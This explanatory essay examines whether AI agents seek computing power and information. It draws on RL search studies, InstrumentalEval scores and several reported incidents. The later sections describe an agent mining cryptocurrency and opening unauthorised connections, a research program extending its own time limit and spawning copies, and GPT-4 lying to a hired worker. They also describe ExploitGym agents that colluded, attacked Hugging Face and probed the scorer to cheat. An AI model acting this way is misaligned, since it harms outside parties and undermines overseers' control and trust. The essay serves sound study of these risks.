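In the most direct statement about total use, Ord wrote in October 2025 that major AI companies had already begun to use more compute to serve models than to train them. This would be consistent with growing demand, but it does not show whether users are bringing harder tasks or a larger number of ordinary ones.

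All of these figures result from people's decisions. Developers choose a model's size and default effort, customers choose which model to buy, and evaluators such as METR decide when to stop a test. A rising bill is therefore not evidence that a model seeks compute. A model could also seek compute while its bill falls, because a company can limit what it uses.

How much more customers will pay for harder tasks depends on what those tasks are worth to them. Greenblatt compares costs with wages, so a task that takes a person twice as long counts as twice as valuable. A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* found this implausibly simple. If the value of the work grows faster than its length, customers could reasonably accept a rising cost per hour. Ord expects some limit, because costs will eventually restrict how many people companies can serve and how many can afford the service.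 He predicts that developers will then return to larger initial training runs and combine them with reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

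## Whether agents with tools go after information and computing power

In the cost records, people decided how much computing to buy. An agent with tools makes some of these decisions itself, such as whether to run another search, open another file or start another program. Researchers have counted such actions during training to see whether reinforcement learning increases them. Developers and outside investigators have also described a few agents that took resources nobody had given them.

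### How training changes the number of searches

A search agent is a language model that can write a query partway through its chain of thought. A program sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The simplest form of training rewards the model only for a correct final answer, not for searching itself.

*Search-R1* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters first learned to cut filler words from its responses. After about 100 training steps, it began to search more often and its reward rose substantially. *ReSearch* (2025) also reports that the number of searches grew throughout training. These findings suggest that training pushes models to gather information, though some of the improvement may have come from using the search results better.

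More searches do not always bring more information. In *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters searched 2.28 times per question before training and 3.00 times after training that rewarded only correct answers. The share of questions on which it repeated an identical query rose from 24% to 42% with one reinforcement learning method and to 54% with another. An identical query usually returns the same results, so the model seems to have learned to make some searches whether or not they bring new information, much as the agent described earlier kept collecting keys it did not need.

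How much agents search also depends on the training method. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that teaches a model to recognize when it has not found enough evidence. By the end of training, the model wrote more than six different queries per question on average. Under two earlier methods, the number of different queries fell during training. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), agents trained under several conditions averaged only 1.7 to 2.2 searches per question, perhaps because most questions needed only a few facts.

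Training can also make an agent search less while it becomes more accurate. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes an agent that developers had already trained on examples of long web research. Reinforcement learning then raised its scores on two tests of hard-to-find facts by 1.56 and 2.19 percentage points. Rounds of tool calls per correct answer fell from 28.09 to 24.01 on one test and from 40.03 to 37.12 on the other. The agent also finished more questions within its limits. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not always make an agent seek more information; it can lengthen a search that was too short and remove redundant steps from one that was too long.

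### Searching too much and stopping too soon

*Search Wisely* (2025) defines two errors. An agent over-searches if it could have worked out the answer from what it knew and had already found. It under-searches if it skips a search and gets that step wrong. To measure over-searching, the researchers stopped the agent just before a search and made it answer from its own knowledge. If that answer matched the one it gave after searching, they counted the search as unnecessary. To find steps where the agent should have searched, they compared its answers with those of a stronger model, which can also be wrong.

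The first measure can count a sensible search as wasted. When the van driver in the earlier example calls about the bridge, the answer usually doesn't change the route. The measure would count those calls as wasted, even though the driver could not have known beforehand which days the call would matter. It works better for facts that the model can already give correctly and with confidence.

However, agents do make needless searches. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the problem is worse in reasoning models and in long conversations, where one needless search tends to lead to others. Searching made the models more accurate on questions that had an answer, but less likely to admit when a question had none. They more often declined to answer when the search results included evidence against an answer.

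How much information a trained agent gathers depends partly on how heavily its developers penalize searching. In *AdaSearch* (2025), a larger penalty led a model to search less, but its accuracy also fell, possibly because it skipped searches it needed. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each search deducts 0.25. A search that raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 80% gains 0.20 points on average, which is less than the penalty, so training will discourage the search even though it helps.

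### What agents do with a fixed budget

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that web search agents soon stopped improving when researchers only raised the number of tool calls they could make. Performance rose further when a small add-on continually showed each agent how much of its budget remained. The agents could benefit from more searches, but they needed to know how many they had left to plan them.

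An agent may also leave much of its budget unused. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), agents forecast the results of language-model training runs. They could take up to 20 turns on each forecast but averaged just over 5 without search tools and 7 to 8 with them. A pilot with 50 questions suggests that stopping early did little harm to their accuracy, and that having data from related runs mattered more than being able to search. A model that answered in a single call, with data from related runs and the training code in its input, had average errors of 0.101 and 0.108 in the pilot's two sets of results. An agent that had the same related runs and could also search research papers and public code did no better, with errors of 0.111 and 0.108. Without the related runs, the searching agent's errors rose to 0.139 and 0.216.

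Longer runs seem to help more when a task has no natural end. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system that analyses a dataset, searches the scientific literature and proposes hypotheses in repeated cycles for up to 12 hours. Scientists working with the developers reported that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the 20 tested. They estimated the value themselves, and independent scientists judged only 79.4% of the statements in the system's reports to be accurate. If the error rate stays the same, a longer run also produces more false statements.

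In all these results, the agents were using a budget they had been given. The agents in the forecasting study ran their programs in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, with no network connection and access to a single folder. Apart from their search tools, they had few ways to get more information or computing power. An experiment on whether agents exceed their budgets would have to give them a way to do so, such as a setting they could change or a supervisor they could ask for more time.

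### What models write about shutdown, copying and hacking

An easier method is to describe a situation to a model and check whether its answer favours the means that instrumental convergence predicts. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) did this with 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval. The tasks cover avoiding shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Hacking and copying are closest to resource-seeking, but the overall score covers all six categories.

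The researchers gave the same tasks to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model whose developers released copies from different stages of training. The last training stage was reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which often lengthens chains of thought. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of at least 0.5 as positive.

| Stage of training | Positive responses | 95% confidence interval |
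|---|---|---|
| After training on example responses | 25.0% | 15.8% to 35.5% |
| After training on preferred responses | 38.2% | 27.6% to 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2% to 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2% to 31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3% to 19.7% |

The final model gave a positive response on 3 tasks where the first version had not, and stopped doing so on 13. In a preliminary test of a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 35.5% before reinforcement learning to 22.4% after. If training on checkable answers steadily taught models to value power and resources, these rates should have risen.

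The fall at the end is better supported than the peak at step 200. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same responses. It agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of them for the final version but on only 55% at the peak, where random guesses would agree about half the time. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response may also have affected the trend. If the later versions wrote longer chains of thought, the limit would have cut off more of their responses before they settled on a plan.

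To study the effect of wording, the researchers labelled 41 of the prompts as openly harmful and 35 as neutral. They also marked prompts that served a social good or presented people as an obstacle. Together, the labels explained about 15% of the variation in scores, and a statistical correction for harmful wording left the decline unchanged. But the prompts differed in more than their wording, so a stronger test would describe the same situation in several ways and compare the responses.

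The test also measures only text. A model may write a plan to copy itself without carrying it out, or take extra resources when it has tools even though it never wrote about doing so. Evidence about actions has to come from agents that could reach resources their developers had not meant them to use.

### Explaining why an agent took a resource

An agent may take a resource because its plan requires it, as the argument about planners predicts. But it may also do so because it is copying what human engineers do, has misunderstood its instructions, or is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way its developers did not intend.

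Reward hacking can look like resource-gathering. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers at OpenAI rewarded a Minecraft agent for obtaining items it would need to make better tools. A glitch in the game could make an item appear in the agent's inventory without the agent having made it. The reward function counted this as success, but the agent could not use the item. The agent learned to trigger the glitch, so it never got the working table it needed to make a pickaxe. The false items would have been useless to an agent that was collecting items for a later plan.

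A version that had first learned from the opening minutes of human games avoided this problem. It already had a strong habit of making the basic tools properly, and could then use them to earn larger rewards. Imitating people had led it to gather real resources rather than the useless ones that the other version gathered in pursuit of reward.

### A research program and its time limit

The company Sakana AI built a program that uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write the code for them and draft papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the developers' paper, reports that when experiments ran past the time limit, the program sometimes tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of trying to make the experiment faster. In another run, it kept starting new copies of its own process until a person had to intervene. In a third, it saved so many copies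 of a network that they took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

The extra time would have helped the program carry out its plan by letting the experiment finish. But the plan need not have involved any general interest in resources. The program noted that a run had timed out after two hours and proposed either raising the limit or handling time-outs another way. Programmers often do the same, and language models have learned from a great deal of their code.

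The program may also not have been told that the limit was a rule. A reader who examined the released code found nothing in the prompts that forbade changing the limit. The change also seemed to be in the experiment's own code, which Sakana AI had asked the program to edit. The released version handles time limits differently from the one in the incident, so the original may have contained a warning. But a program that changes a number in code it was asked to edit is not clearly taking more than it was given.

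The other two events are weaker evidence still. In one, the prompt told the model that "we" would run a certain command after each change, and the model may have thought it should add the command itself. In the other, saving a network at every training step used a lot of storage but did not help the experiment. Reward hacking in the strict sense is unlikely in any of the three cases, because Sakana AI used existing language models and did not train them on this work. However, earlier training on programming tasks may have taught the models to remove whatever stops a program from finishing.

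Sakana AI could test these explanations by explicitly telling the program not to change the limit. If the program still extended it about as often, misunderstanding would be a much less likely explanation. If the program extended the limit after the experiment had finished, a plan to complete the experiment could not explain that behaviour.

### Unauthorised use of hardware in training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a more serious case involving ROME, a language-model agent for programming. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the developers' servers. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack. They then compared the alert times with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had used graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, and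 in one instance it had opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the company.

Nobody had asked for either action, and the tasks did not require them. The agent diverted hardware that the developers had provided for another purpose, so it went beyond its permitted use but did not obtain any additional processors. Mining also uses up computing power to earn money. A planner might mine to buy something useful, but the developers do not describe any such intention or any spending.

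The developers call the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The evidence for "instrumental" is thin, because in their account of the incident they do not identify a goal that the mining served. Press reports supplied one. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that the agent had apparently determined that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. However, the developers wrote that the tasks did not require these actions.

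Imitation is at least as plausible an explanation. ROME had learned from about a million public code repositories, and its developers also built tasks from terminal sessions that people had posted on developer forums. This material could well include mining software, and during reinforcement learning an agent may run a familiar program for no reason connected to the task. The developers do not say whether the agent wrote the mining program or downloaded it. Reward hacking is less plausible, because they mention no way that mining could have raised the agent's reward. The agent's written reasoning from those episodes would help decide between these explanations.

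Earlier reporting had similarly exaggerated an agent's initiative. In 2023, the press described how GPT-4 hired a person online to solve a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. According to Dharna and colleagues, this happened in a safety test by the Alignment Research Center, whose researchers suggested hiring a worker, supplied the account and carried out the steps on the web. GPT-4 itself chose to tell the worker, falsely, that it had poor eyesight. The case is evidence that the model would deceive someone to complete a step, but not that it thought of getting human help.

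### The search for the scorer in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research study the records, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

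The investigators had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. One agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring for anything useful | 44 |
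| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the agents, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis and noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records it read.

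The agents therefore mainly wanted information, as part of a plan to get past the test's scorer. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and agents given these tasks looked for a way to pass anyway. They had already worked out the answers, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained improperly. Learning how the scorer worked could help them avoid this.

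That belief was false, because OpenAI's scorer did not read those records. Any agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had. The agents judged the information valuable, but it could not have improved their scores. Accurately describing the scorer to the agents would have removed the main reason for the attack, but they would also have learned that cheating worked.

This case is directly relevant to satisficers because each task required only a pass, not the best possible result. The agents with impossible tasks were in much the same position as the satisficer in the earlier illustration, which could not meet its standard and kept thinking until something stopped it. Their budgets let many of them run for days, and they kept looking for help well outside the test.

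They also shared their existing computing budgets. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and far more budget left. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably make those agents fail their own tasks, so that the group could learn from the results. At least one agent agreed to run such an experiment with a very large budget remaining, after reasoning that its chance of passing was probably close to zero. This sharing moved computing between agents, which OpenAI's isolation should have prevented, but it did not increase the total.

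Some of the agents went beyond that total by gaining the use of someone else's computing environment and, later, control of an internal OpenAI system. The outside environment helped them mostly by giving them freer access to the internet, so even here they seem to have wanted computing resources largely as a way to get information.

Some of the agents' reasoning resembles a calculation of the value of information. One agent planned an experiment on the scorer but cancelled it after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining the agent's own attempt. Other agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them but hoped to find something useful.

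Reward hacking explains the purpose of the attack, which was to get a passing score without doing the task as intended. It is compatible here with an explanation based on planning, because the agents planned how to cheat and sought information for that plan. Misread instructions explain much less, because the instructions specified which weakness the agents had to use, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. However, some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations. That could explain why so many joined the attack without working out whether it would help them.

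These agents compared options in long chains of thought, so their behavior is evidence about systems that plan while they act. It does not show whether a policy that answers in a single forward pass would have done anything similar.

### Why the cases give no rate

Measuring how often agents take resources requires counting the occasions on which they could have done so, including those on which they did not. Sakana AI's program produced hundreds of papers, but its developers report only that it tried to extend the time limit "in some cases", not how many runs reached the limit. ROME's developers report that the violations recurred across several runs, without saying how many episodes they examined for each one. Their first warning came from a firewall, which would not detect an agent that wasted computing power without sending unusual traffic.

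People also tend to write up the events that surprise them. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts, which they chose because the behaviour was unexpected. Such a collection can show that a behaviour occurs, but adding more accounts would not show how common it is. Published accounts can also make a behaviour seem rarer than it is, since companies may not detect or publish everything their agents do.

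The Hugging Face records contain far more agents, but the percentages vary widely depending on which agents are counted. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, 6% of them (1,200) exchanged messages and 3.5% (700) joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that were using the message board when the attack sped up, more than 90% joined. The first two percentages are low partly because many agents never found the board and so never had to choose whether to join. The 533 had already begun to look for ways around the test, many of them because their tasks were impossible.

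Those 533 agents also did not decide independently. They read the same messages, used methods that a few other agents had discovered, and sometimes took assignments from those agents. If the first successful agent had failed or held back, hundreds of others might never have joined.
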